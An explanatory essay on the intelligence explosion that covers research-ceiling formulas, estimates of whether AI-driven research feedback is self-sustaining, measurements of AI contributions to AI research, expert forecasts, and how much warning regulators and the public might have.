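Even unlimited computing might not remove every limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula for the most research that is possible when AI can do only some of the tasks involved:

maximum research = human labour ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the formula applies when it is below 1. These are the ceilings for two values of σ, compared with research by humans alone:

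| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is close to 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column matches Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. When AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks, the researchers can all move to the remaining tenth, and the work goes ten times as fast. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing too little of another, the limit is much higher. There is always a limit while humans remain necessary, but a limit of 100 or 10,000 times the previous pace is too high to be reassuring. The last few tasks matter most, because going from 90% to 99% raises the limit by more than automating the first 90% did.

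### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI has helped to improve AI in small ways for years. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is now strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026), which assesses the risks of advanced AI, that they want to know whether to expect AI abilities to grow faster than in the past five years.

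They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. As an example of one point on this index, they give the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. The feedback then works as follows:

1. Researchers find a way to train models 1% more efficiently.
2. The next model scores about 0.065 points higher.
3. Because the model is better, the company's research becomes more productive.
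4. The additional research leads to further gains in efficiency.

If the last step brings another 1%, the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%, since 0.065 × 15% is roughly 1%.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was close to zero, and 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. At 15% a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. At 9%, each round of improvement is only about 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the gains fade unless the company adds more researchers or computers.

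Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure also covers only the human part of research, and computing makes up much of the rest. If the true factor were two, the gain would be about 4% per point. This seems to support their conclusion, but they also stress that the benefit per point has been rising. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger benefit from the last few.

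The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that training methods become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a benefit of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs that this is happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. "Not yet self-sustaining" therefore seems a reasonable best guess, with a large margin of error in both directions.

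Progress can stay very fast despite this result, as long as AI companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips keep growing at their recent rates. The leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and the stock of chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. AI could also become better than its designers at AI research without the feedback ever passing the threshold.

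Even if the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress, the acceleration may not last. An AI might double the efficiency of a part of the training process that was at 50% of its maximum, leaving nothing more to gain there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also think AI may improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, including much of AI research, but slowly at everything else. Chalmers raised a similar possibility in 2010, when he asked whether an explosion in programming ability would bring an equal explosion in the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

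### What AI now contributes to AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the work has changed. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote their code themselves. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and since 2025 they have used agents that can write and edit whole files. These are some of the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues and Whitfill and Wu collected:

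| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged lines of code per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of how much more productive Claude makes them | About 4 times |
| METR | The same kind of estimate from technical workers in early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025 |
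| Google DeepMind | Training time saved by discoveries of its AlphaEvolve agent | 1% |

The largest number is for code output, the measure least closely tied to research progress. The study of GitHub developers showed that people can produce many times as much code while releasing only slightly more software. The 64% figure is more interesting because it concerns choosing what to try next, the part of research that people often expect to remain human. But it comes from a company assessing its own product, and it measures the quality of choices at single points in a project rather than whether the project led to a discovery.

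AI companies also test their models on fixed research problems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of code run better. The same models still usually fail at complex debugging, where they have to find out why something doesn't work.

The Decoder reports that METR tried a harder version of the optimization task. Volunteers had long competed to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 that was already close to the record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The models made only small improvements. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, to gain each further 1%, so a human team with the same budget might have gained about 4%. METR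 considers this estimate very uncertain.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference between the tests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it fills baskets quickly at first in a new orchard but finds almost nothing in one that people have already picked over. The volunteers had found most of the easy improvements to NanoGPT before the AI models started on it.

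This makes it risky to extrapolate from a spectacular result on code that nobody had tried to improve. It would be just as risky to assume that models will never become more capable. Each new model may find harder improvements that the last one couldn't, and an intelligence explosion depends on whether those improvements help its makers build a more capable model.

### What forecasters expect

People who expect rapid change often base their forecasts on the number of AI workers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two as AI agents take over research and engineering. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Bostrom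 thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, whenever it came, would very likely take between minutes and a few years.

Other forecasts are more cautious. In August 2025, METR published a survey on how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of training methods. AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters discussed earlier, gave 8%. Thorstad thinks a full intelligence explosion is unlikely at any date.

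These forecasts concern different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. Clark's could come true without any acceleration, if the AI took as long to build its successor as people would have and the successor were no better than theirs. A workforce of 300,000 agents could also spend most of its time waiting for computers. The survey is more than a year old, and some participants might answer differently now that coding agents are more widely used.

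Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future, though they don't give a date. They list things besides a shortage of ideas that could prevent it. Computing power has to keep growing, and that takes money, electricity and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

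### How much warning people would have

If an AI has to learn before it can surpass its designers, they have time to notice how it is changing and decide what to do. How useful that time is depends on where the AI does its learning and who is monitoring it.

Much of this improvement could happen inside one company. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, each 30% better than the last, and releases one model a year. Each release is almost three times as good as the previous one. Then suppose AI systems doing the research cut the time between models to one month. The company still releases one model a year, but each release is about 23 times as good as the last. Outsiders never use the eleven models in between, so they can't learn from the mistakes those models would have made. Ord gives this as one reason AI systems that improve AI might be extremely dangerous. He adds that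 a lead of a few months over a rival company would become a much larger lead in ability.

This learning could also be over quickly, because many copies share it. People inside the company might not notice it, because a fast learner that is still behind looks much like a slow one, as in the overtaking example. A better early sign would be how quickly successive systems improve, or how much less practice each one needs. If an AI was improving mainly at AI research, outsiders who judged it by its work in medicine or law might see nothing unusual.

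If AI research needs ever more computers, an intelligence explosion needs new data centres, which neighbours, electricity companies and governments can see years in advance. If thought can largely make up for a lack of extra computers, the explosion could happen in existing data centres. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore suggest very different amounts of warning, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

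Ord mentions several ways companies or governments could create more time, including a limit on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses when a system reaches a certain level. His mathematics suggests that a minimum wait of six months between generations would rule out a runaway process that was over in a week. But in the example above, the system went from 42 to 1,806 during one such wait, so the people in charge would have to use each pause to find out what the current system could do and whether it was safe to let it build the next.
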